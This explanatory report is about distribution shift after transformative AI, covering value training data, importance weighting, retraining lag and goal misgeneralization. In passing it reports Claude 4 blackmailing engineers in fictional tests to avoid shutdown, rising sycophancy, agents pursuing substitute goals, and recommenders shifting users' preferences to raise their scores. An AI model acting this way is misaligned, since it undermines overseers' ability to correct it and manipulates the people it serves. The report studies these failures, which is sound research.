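# Distribution shift after transformative AI: why values trained on present data may fail in new situations

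## What value training is, and what a distribution shift is

AI systems that talk with people or act for them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn about human values from text that people wrote, examples of good conduct, and ratings of one answer against another. All of this data comes from the present or the past. A system that keeps working while the world changes will eventually meet situations that its data do not cover, and it may not behave as people would want in them. Engineers call a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it meets in use a distribution shift. This report is about the shift that might follow if AI transformed society.

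The usual name for AI that could do so is transformative AI. Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined it for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify how the transition would come about. He wanted a more inclusive term than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", so a system that lacked many human abilities could still qualify. Readers tended to underestimate how large a transition he meant, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. Those measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

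### Value training, step by step

Value training is any training meant to make an AI learn human values and act on them. It builds on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Most of what a model learns about human morals probably comes from this text, though hardly anyone wrote it to instruct a machine. The later stages use far less data. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), OLMo 2, a model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published, was pretrained on 22.4 terabytes of text, then trained on 939,000 example conversations, 378,000 preference samples and 29,900 tasks whose answers a program can check.

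After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of sources for Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. Of 2.1 million examples, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between the public and ChatGPT. Another 186,345 are Python programming exercises, which have little to do with values, and 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. The answers often come from a different source than the questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers replaced answers from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

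The next stage of training uses ratings. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) lists known weaknesses of this method. Raters bring the biases of their own cultures, they judge complex work badly, and a single reward model may not capture the values of a diverse society.

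Many of today's "human" ratings involve no human rater. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference stage used 125,000 pairs that a fixed heuristic ordered, 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (roughly, siding with the user whatever the facts) more than doubled. The rate was higher after training on the heuristic's pairs alone than after training on GPT-4.1's alone.

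Some developers also write down what they want from a model, in a document called a constitution or model spec. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic intends for its models. Anthropic mostly prefers explaining values to setting strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, while good judgement can adapt to a new one. It is betting that a model trained this way will behave well in situations outside its training data.

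Anthropic uses Claude's constitution at several stages of training, and *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude itself uses it to construct synthetic training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The model first reads machine-written documents about the constitution, along with stories of AIs that behave admirably. It then learns from example conversations, and finally from reinforcement learning in varied environments. In one set of conversations, users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude did nearly all the writing for this set, using the constitution and instructions that people supplied. It drafted the users' problems from sections of the constitution, revised them, answered them, and rewrote each answer with the relevant section at hand.

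Human judgement enters this pipeline at a few points, and models use it to produce much more training data. Synthetic data can describe a future no one has seen, but judgements about what would be right in that future still come from present people or from models that learned from them.

Gaps in training data already cause problems. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chat, but customers were beginning to use such models in agentic settings, where a model takes a series of actions with tools. In fictional agentic test scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap in the training data was largely responsible.

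### A formal definition

Machine learning researchers were already studying distribution shift in the 2000s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) was an early paper to describe it as an AI safety problem, using the example of a cleaning robot that learns its work in one place and then does it in another.

Let *x* stand for a situation, meaning everything the AI has in front of it when it acts. Training situations come from a distribution P, in which each has probability p(x). Later situations come from Q, with probability q(x). Write a(x) for the AI's action and v(x) for what people would want in that situation, and let L measure how bad the mismatch is. The expected error in later use is then

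R(Q) = E[ L(a(x), v(x)) ], with *x* drawn from Q.

Training lowers R(P), the same average over training situations. A low R(P) implies a low R(Q) only if P and Q are alike in the ways that matter. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift as any difference between the two *joint* distributions of situations and right answers. This definition covers at least three quite different events.

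- Situations become more or less common while the right answers stay put. A medical assistant that learned mostly from young patients' questions now hears mostly from old ones.
- The right answer changes for the same situation. A familiar voice on the telephone used to be decent evidence of who was calling, and once anyone can clone a voice, a bank's assistant should no longer release money on the strength of it.
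- Situations arrive that had no probability under P at all, so that p(x) = 0 and q(x) > 0. The 2016 cleaning robot has never seen a pet, finds one in an office and tries to wash it with soap.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turned a very similar division into a measurement. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a person has a job. It learned from census data for West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and it fell to 61% in Maryland. To find out why a model loses accuracy, they build a shared distribution S that puts most weight on the kinds of people common in both states. Writing r(P, x) and r(Q, x) for the expected error on *x* under the old and the new right answers, they split the change exactly:

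R(Q) − R(P) = { E_S[r(P, x)] − E_P[r(P, x)] } + E_S[r(Q, x) − r(P, x)] + { E_Q[r(Q, x)] − E_S[r(Q, x)] }

The first term is large if Maryland has more of the people whose employment was already hard for the model to predict in West Virginia. In that case, reweighting the old data may be enough. The middle term is large if people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states, which calls for new labels or better features. The last term reflects people who were rare or absent in the West Virginia data, and a new survey is needed to cover them.

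Whether a change counts as a new answer or a new situation depends partly on how much *x* includes. If the description of the telephone call includes the fact that voice cloning is cheap, then the right answer has not changed, and the situation is one that the old data never contained. Cai and colleagues recommend something similar, which is to look for extra features that make the relation between situation and answer stable. But a richer description leaves more situations with no precedent. For values this seems a real trade-off, and no choice of description removes the difficulty.

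### Why reweighting cannot reach unseen situations

The standard statistical cure for a shift is importance weighting. If a kind of situation will be ten times as common later as it was in training, count each training example of it ten times. In general each example gets the weight q(x)/p(x). Assume that the right answers have not changed, and write L(x) for the error on situation *x*. For a finite list of situations, the true error under Q splits into two sums:

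R(Q) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x) + Σ q(x) · L(x)

The sum on the left covers situations with p(x) > 0, and the sum on the right covers those with p(x) = 0. Weighting the training data lets us estimate the left-hand sum but not the right-hand one, because the data contain no examples where p(x) = 0 and the ratio q(x)/p(x) is undefined there.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examines importance weighting, which estimates a model's error in later situations by reweighting its training data. It proves that the weighted error equals the true error when the training data cover every situation that can occur later. It also proves that when they do not, the weighted error is lower than the true error for every possible model, provided that the loss is always above zero, as it is with the usual training losses.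 The method then errs in the dangerous direction, by making a system look better than it is.

They also give a small demonstration with coloured points in a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data cover only the two squares on the left, while the test data cover all four. Importance weighting does well in one arrangement and fails completely in another. The weights hold no information about the squares on the right, so they can't explain the success in the first arrangement.

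The weighted estimate becomes unreliable well before p(x) reaches zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that its variance is very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close. Suppose a kind of situation makes up 0.1% of 10,000 training examples and will make up 20% of later use. Those ten examples then get a weight of 200 each and together account for a fifth of the estimate's total weight. By the usual formula, the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 250. *Mandoline* (2021) reports the same effect when a classifier estimates the weights and only a few of the old examples fall inside the new region.

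Methods that can handle regions missing from the original training data do so by using data from those regions. Fang and colleagues add a few labelled examples from the missing region to the training set. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need individual labels, but one of its experiments on handwritten digits still uses two sets of 50 images from the new distribution. This approach works well for images, but nobody can yet collect such a sample of human values in a transformed society.

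### A worked example

Suppose an AI acts wrongly in 1% of familiar situations and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If *u* is the share of situations that are unfamiliar, its overall error rate is 0.01 × (1 − *u*) + 0.30 × *u*.

| Unfamiliar share | Total error | Part of all errors that falls in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1.03% | about 3% |
| 1% | 1.29% | about 23% |
| 5% | 2.45% | about 61% |
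| 20% | 6.8% | about 88% |

The AI is the same in every row. If 0.1% of situations are unfamiliar, a developer who tests it on 10,000 cases will expect about 103 errors. Only three of these come from unfamiliar situations, and the developer could easily mistake them for noise. More training on familiar cases would not help much. Even if it cut the familiar error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the total error rate would still be about 6.1% once a fifth of situations are unfamiliar.

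The example assumes that the 30% figure is known. If unfamiliar situations had zero probability under P, the developer could not measure it directly. The table also counts all mistakes equally, although under L a rare mistake could be far worse than the rest. The example does not show how far *u* would actually rise, but *Distribution Shifts and the Importance of AI Safety* argues that advanced AI would itself enlarge the shift.

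### Knowing, caring and succeeding

The error L shows that an action went wrong, but not why. Askell and colleagues trace most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good action. A slightly different division is more useful here, because the knowledge an AI may lack in a changed world includes knowledge of human values. An AI may not know what people value, may know but not be motivated to act on it, or may know and be motivated but still fail.

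An AI that runs a hospital's waiting list could fail in three ways when a wholly new kind of treatment appears. The first is a failure of knowing: it may misjudge how patients would weigh the new treatment against the old ones, perhaps because present data do not settle the question. The second is a failure of caring, where "caring" means only what steers the system's choices and implies nothing about feelings. The AI may predict patients' wishes correctly but keep shortening the list regardless, because a short list and healthy patients always went together in training. Third, it may understand and pursue what patients want but harm them because it is wrong about how the treatment works.

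Each of these can fail while the others hold. Kutasov and colleagues say a key risk of training on documents is that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. Such a model could recite the text perfectly, so testing its knowledge of the text would not reveal the problem. Ji and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Such a system would do more damage than a less competent one with the wrong goal.

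The distinction also affects what a test can show. Asking a model what people would want measures its knowledge, while watching it act measures all three at once. Even then, a model with the wrong goal can do well in familiar situations if that goal happens to lead to the same actions there as the right one.

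## How advanced AI changes the situations in which AI must act

The share of an AI's work that is unfamiliar will depend on how much and how fast AI changes the world. In *Distribution Shifts and the Importance of AI Safety* (2022), Leon Lang argued that advanced AI would greatly widen the gap between training and use. He meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter condition than transformative AI. His argument has four premises.

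1. **Autonomy.** Once machines are better and cheaper at everything, a human who must approve each step is the slowest part of any process. Firms and states gain by giving AI access to important computer systems and infrastructure, and those that hold back lose to those that don't.
2. **Innovation.** People can copy an AI for as long as materials and electricity last, and AI can do the research that improves AI. Lang expects the rate of innovation to rise far above anything seen before.
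3. **Distance.** An autonomous AI meets situations that its more constrained training did not include, and new inventions keep changing the world around it. The gap grows over time.
4. **Loss of steering.** If nobody has solved the distribution shift problem by then, AI systems will behave in increasingly alien ways, at a time when people depend on them heavily and can't oversee everything they do.

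Lang accepts that today's errors are usually recoverable, because developers notice a failure, retrain the system and try again. But he worries that this stops working once AI is powerful and widespread.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the new evidence concerns the innovation premise, and much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early-2026 revision, estimates that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and said that the tasks it had at the time couldn't reliably measure longer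 horizons.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. According to the second half of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

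Reinforcement learning has driven AI progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. No program can check a judgement about what people would want in an unprecedented situation. AI might therefore speed up the technical changes that create such situations well before it gets good at judging them.

There are two reasons not to extrapolate the time horizons too confidently. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real work is messier than any benchmark. He found in OpenAI's data on its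 internal work that the length of task its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside study of AI's contribution to AI research. Its main finding is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models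 from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Other figures are self-reported. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's models rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Neither number measures the same thing as METR's 1.9, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason to treat self-reports with care.

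The evidence on autonomy is mixed. METR found that human researchers still control the process and use AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who took METR to conclude that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nonetheless found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. Anthropic kept accelerating while its chief executive was calling for an industry-wide slowdown during the same months. This fits Lang's claim about competition,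 but the evidence comes from only one company over one year.

All this concerns progress in AI itself. Lang's second premise also requires that progress to spread into medicine, manufacturing, law and daily life, where trials, construction and politics take time. None of these figures measures how much the situations in which AI is used differ from its training data, or shows people losing the ability to steer.

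### Where unfamiliar situations come from

An AI that gains **new powers or access** can face a new situation even if nothing around it has changed. Suppose one assistant drafts a hospital's drug orders and another places them. Both read the same stock list, but only the second has to decide whether to spend the money when no one will check. In the notation of the previous section, *x* must include what the AI can do. A more capable model may also notice options that an earlier version missed.

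**New technologies** change what an action leads to, as voice cloning did for the bank's assistant. Technologies also interact, and someone has to find out which interactions matter. Most won't, but the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of technologies. Ten technologies make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.

**New kinds of beings and institutions** are a more fundamental change, because they affect who has moral claims and who makes decisions. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers a world in which AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. An institution could automate all the work it needs to survive. It could also preserve whole minds, including digital copies of human ones, and ask for their judgements long afterwards. Present norms for governments and companies developed when institutions needed human staff, who could refuse an order,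 leak a document or resign. An AI trained on present data would learn how much obedience institutions deserve from examples that had this safeguard.

When many AIs deal with one another, they can produce situations that none of their developers planned. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes work on multiple learning systems whose training data depend on their combined actions. For example, two shops might each use a pricing system that learned from human competitors. Once both shops automate, each system responds mostly to the other, and retraining one changes the data for both. A developer can test its own system thoroughly and still not know what will happen when a rival updates its system.

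### Shifts that an AI causes through its own use

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines **auto-induced distributional shift** as a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. If a crash-prediction system trained on summer data has to make predictions in snow, the shift is an ordinary one, because the system didn't cause the snow. A news recommender causes the shift itself when it drives away moderate readers or changes what the remaining readers want to click on.

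Such shifts can be good. A working collision alarm makes crashes rarer, which changes the data that future alarms will learn from. They become a problem when a system can improve its score by changing people. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by learning readers' tastes better or by making those tastes easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues point out that human feedback has the same weakness, because a system can score better by making human preferences easier to satisfy.

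Researchers tested this with a small prediction problem. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so guessing zero for both minimizes its expected error on the current step. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step, which reduces later errors. Learners given ordinary training passed the test by not exploiting this effect. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. The measure of success was the same in both cases, but population-based training compared learners' results over longer periods, so it favoured those that happened to reduce their later errors in this way.

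In a simulated news recommender, the same change made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulation was built to include such drift, so it shows that a training method can amplify the effect but gives little evidence of how large the effect is on real platforms. Moving learners between copies of the environment fixed the problem in the small test but did not work well for the recommender.

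Retraining on fresh data is the usual response to shifts of this kind. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out when it settles down. Take a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the high scorers more prominently. Let *f\** be a video's quality and f(t) the site's prediction in round *t*. Average watch time is then αf\* + βf(t), where β is the strength of the feedback, and the next round of training gives

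f(t+1) = [ αf\* + βf(t) ] / (1 + δ)

where δ is a penalty that holds predictions down. The predictions settle, at αf\*/(1 + δ − β), if the size of β is less than 1 + δ. Let α and *f\** both be 1, and start from a prediction of 0 with no penalty. With β = 0.5 the predictions go 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2. With β = 1.5 they go 1, 2.5, 4.75 and grow without limit, though a penalty of δ = 1 brings them back to a limit of 2.

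This is somewhat encouraging, because even strong feedback need not produce runaway predictions if the data contain some signal that does not depend on the model. But a system can still settle on wrong predictions. Hardt also lets β differ between items. Two videos of equal quality, one with β = 0 and the other with β = 0.8, settle at 1 and 5 if there is no penalty. A site that retrained faithfully would find its predictions confirmed each time, even though its own promotion caused the whole difference. *Performative Prediction* (2020), an earlier paper on the same theory, makes the related point that a model can be the best fit to the data it induces without being the best model to deploy, once its effect on the data is counted.

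Once people have lived with AI advice for ten years, the ratings they give for value training will partly reflect that advice, so agreement between the AI and its raters will be weaker evidence that the AI is right. Hardt's results assume that deployment can make a situation more or less common but can't create one that had no probability before. They therefore don't cover wholly new situations, which reweighting also fails to reach. If the underlying signal keeps changing, retraining may never settle at a single point.

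### A simple model of the retraining lag

Whether retraining keeps up is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each month a fraction *d* of the decisions that were still familiar becomes unfamiliar, and that developers retrain the AI's values every *L* months. After one month a share 1 − *d* is still familiar, after two months (1 − *d*)², and so on. Just before retraining, the unfamiliar share is

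u = 1 − (1 − d)^L

The table combines this with the invented error rates from the previous section, 1% for familiar decisions and 30% for unfamiliar ones.

| Newly unfamiliar each month (*d*) | Months between retrainings (*L*) | Unfamiliar share just before retraining | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | about 1.3% |
| 1% | 12 | about 11% | about 4.3% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 12 | about 72% | about 22% |

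Yearly retraining with slow change and monthly retraining with fast change give nearly the same *u*. When *d* is small, *u* is close to *d* × *L*, so if change becomes twice as fast, developers must retrain about twice as often to keep *u* the same.

The model's assumption that each retraining makes every decision familiar again is optimistic. If retraining makes only half of the unfamiliar decisions familiar, then with *d* = 10% and monthly retraining, the unfamiliar share just before each retraining settles at about 18%. If a company retrains every month on judgements that are already six months old, its data is seven months old by the end of each cycle, and the unfamiliar share is then about 52%. However, the 30% error rate may be too high, because a good AI model might handle many unfamiliar decisions correctly by extending what it already knows. No one has measured *d* for values, so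 the table shows how the quantities relate and is not a forecast.

### Does the concept explain anything?

The post *my understanding of the alignment problem* divides the problem into "evaluation breakdown", where people fail to recognise bad behaviour during training, and "high-level distribution shift", where training never covered a similar enough situation. A reader objected that everything undergoes distribution shift all the time and most of it does no harm, and gave two counterexamples. A model could stay in one environment and grow more intelligent until it realised that it could betray its developers. Humans became dangerous to other species because of skills that evolved in their ancestral environment, and they then used those skills to change that environment. In both cases, the shift seems to result from the underlying danger rather than cause it.

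The post's author replied that both cases fit the division, because either the bad behaviour occurred in training and no one recognised it, or training did not include the situation. The reader answered that any catastrophe would then count as distribution shift by definition, since no catastrophe happened in training.

I think that answer is right about the broad concept, but I would put the point in terms of what the concept must do.

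To be useful, an account of distribution shift has to identify which shifts are dangerous. Describing how quickly decisions become unfamiliar, whether old data cover them, and whether people can undo the resulting errors helps more with this than stating that the world will differ from the training data. Liu and colleagues work in this direction by linking specific causes of shift to specific safety problems. In some cases a method for handling the shift also serves the safety goal, and in others one problem formally reduces to the other.

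The objection still has some force. Distribution shift can explain why an AI with decent values misjudges a new kind of case, but not why a capable AI would come to want something harmful. Explaining that requires looking at what training produced inside the model.

### Could developers keep correcting errors?

A reader of Lang's essay asked why people couldn't keep correcting the AI by trial and error whenever something went wrong. The reader thought the argument also needed the claim that an AI with the wrong goals would seek power and resist being stopped. Lang agreed that there was a gap. He had pictured training as ending once the AI was in use, but it can continue afterward. If it does, he wrote, one must either give stronger reasons to expect catastrophe or show that the training signal can't keep up with the pace of development.

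AI that accelerates research may change the world faster than retraining can keep up, but it can also accelerate the work of correcting models. Long gaps between retrainings are not inevitable, since Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. However, people may not get faster at noticing new kinds of problems, agreeing on what should happen, and supplying good corrections. Even monthly retraining would help little if the examples of good conduct used in training were a year out of date.

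The same lag does more harm at scale, because copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake everywhere until someone fixes it. Thousands of human officials who meet a new case will make different mistakes, and some will get it right.

The stronger objection to relying on quick correction is that some errors are irreversible. Suppose each unfamiliar decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible harm. Over a million such decisions, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Frequent retraining reduces the number of unfamiliar decisions, but it can't reverse the release of a pathogen or a transfer of power.

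This reply shows that trial and error isn't enough wherever a single mistake can be permanent, but it doesn't show that humans would lose the ability to steer. A society could keep people in charge of irreversible decisions and let AI learn from its errors elsewhere. It could also slow the changes down. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an extreme case in which an institution halts technological progress so that it never faces a question it can't answer with its original values. To rule such measures out, Lang needs either the reader's claim about AIs that resist correction or his own premise that anyone who held back would lose out to competitors. The second is a claim about politics and economics, and people can act to make it false.

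## Why present data do not settle what people would want in new situations

Training data can fit several different values equally well. If those values lead to the same action in every situation the data cover but to different actions elsewhere, more of the same data won't show which of them people hold. This is called underdetermination. How often an AI errs in unfamiliar situations depends on what it learned from familiar ones, though people can limit the damage from its errors by keeping irreversible decisions for themselves.

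### Many values fit the same data

As before, let v(x) be what people would want in situation *x*. The data contain only some situations, x₁ to xₙ, with an answer yᵢ for each. Any function *w* that gives the same answers there is a candidate for *v*, so the set of candidates is

F = { w : w(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n }

If people answered without mistakes, *v* is in F, but so are many other functions. Suppose the data leave out *k* situations, each with two possible answers. Each combination of answers for them makes a different candidate, so F has 2^k members. With ten missing situations, there are 1,024 candidates, and in any one of those situations half the candidates give one answer and half give the other.

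For example, suppose a classifier is trained on pictures in which lions are always in the desert and huskies are always in snow. The data include no lions in snow or huskies in the desert. Each of these combinations could get either label, so four rules fit the data perfectly.

| Picture | Go by the animal | Go by the background | "Husky" only for a husky in snow | "Lion" only for a lion in the desert |
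|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert (in training) | lion | lion | lion | lion |
| Husky in snow (in training) | husky | husky | husky | husky |
| Lion in snow | lion | husky | lion | husky |
| Husky in desert | husky | lion | lion | husky |

A million more pictures of lions in the desert would not eliminate any of these rules, but one correctly labelled picture of a lion in snow would eliminate two of them.

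A real classifier ends up with one rule, and its inductive bias (its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others) largely determines which. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use a very similar example with wolves on snow and foxes on grass, where the classifier may learn only to tell white from green because that is the simplest difference. They also cite a medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting chest drains, which treat collapsed lungs, so it would have been least useful for undiagnosed patients. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes a learner that has seen only small black dogs. "Small and black" may separate them perfectly from everything else nearby, but in the wider world this rule counts black rocks as dogs and leaves out white poodles.

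The counting argument is not enough on its own, because it applies to every kind of learning, including the kinds that work. Most of the functions in F are also absurd. Filan gave an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Someone wants a high bank balance, and their behaviour so far fits that wish. It fits equally well a wish for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain (a public ledger that keeps getting longer) reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, replied that an AI should ignore a reversal for which there is no evidence, as people already do with theories about the physical world. If the person really had such a preference, it would leave traces in what they said or did.

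This reply deals with arbitrary candidates, but it doesn't help with the lions, because going by the animal and going by the background are both simple, natural rules. The practical questions are which natural candidate a learner's bias favours and whether it is the one people meant.

### CoinRun and later experiments

The best-known experiment on this is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an AI agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to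 the end of the level.

They also tested whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall by making the wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. A second component of the system, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A single training run had therefore produced different substitutes for the coin in two parts of the same system. The coin may still have influenced the agent's behavior, because the agent missed it less often than one that couldn't see it would have.

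Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. This is encouraging, because the training levels did not have to include every later position. But the researchers already knew which two features to separate, and they could put the coin wherever they liked.

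Another game from the same 2021 paper is more relevant to a changing economy. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. The game contained no new objects, but keys had become plentiful, so collecting all of them no longer served the goal. Values that an AI learns from people who live with scarcity might fail similarly if AI made many things abundant, though a maze game is weak evidence for that.

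*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can fail to rule out a substitute goal if too few training situations are telling. A situation is telling if an agent that pursues the substitute goal there can do badly by the true one. Scores run from 0 to 1, α is the share of training situations that are telling, and training may stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible. The paper proves that if α is no larger than ε, an agent can pursue the substitute goal everywhere and still count as successfully trained. With α = 0.5% and ε = 1%, the agent could fail completely in every telling situation and lose only half a percentage point from its average score.

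Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training situations, looking for those with the highest regret, meaning the largest gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the coin then gets more and more levels in which ignoring it lowers its score. They prove that an agent within ε of the best result under this method also stays within ε of the best possible score after any shift, provided the new situations belong to the range the designers specified. In their experiments, existing versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it.

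The proof assumes that developers can train the agent in informative situations and reward it reliably there. Both are easy in a maze, but not for a society that doesn't exist yet.

Agents can behave consistently even when training leaves their goals underdetermined. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. Training did not determine how an agent should choose between the objects in a pair. The researchers gave each object a score based on choices in three quarters of the pairs, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time.

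Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but in one of the 2021 mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. Agents trained in two stages also kept goals from the first stage after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. So even if the data don't settle an agent's goal, researchers may be able to predict it from the order and content of its training. The agents were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, and it is unclear how well the approach would work for language models.

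Language models also start with a large advantage over a CoinRun agent, which knew nothing about coins outside the game. They learn from text about lions, money and imagined futures, which should make the intended reading much easier to find. But a model can be capable of the right answer and still not give it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model deliberately built so that reinforcement learning on one set of questions improved its answers to them but cut its accuracy to zero on identical questions with a different label. Because the set-up was artificial, the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

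### When the concepts themselves break

In the lion and coin examples, people could immediately say what the right answer was. That is harder when the world changes so much that the concepts they would use to answer no longer apply. Armstrong developed a vocabulary for this problem, which is set out in a primer he co-wrote with Franklin and others.

- **Model splintering** happens when features or concepts that worked in one model of the world break down in the move to another.
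- **Value splintering** happens when a goal, reward or preference becomes invalid as a result.
- **Concept extrapolation** means extending a concept to the new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.
- **Value extrapolation** is concept extrapolation for a value, a goal or a preference.

Their main example is the definition of death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and always went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking the next day. A stopped heart no longer always came with the other two signs, so it became unclear what a rule against causing death prohibited. A police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. People switched to a definition based on the brain, and they would have to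 revise it again if medicine learned to rebuild brains.

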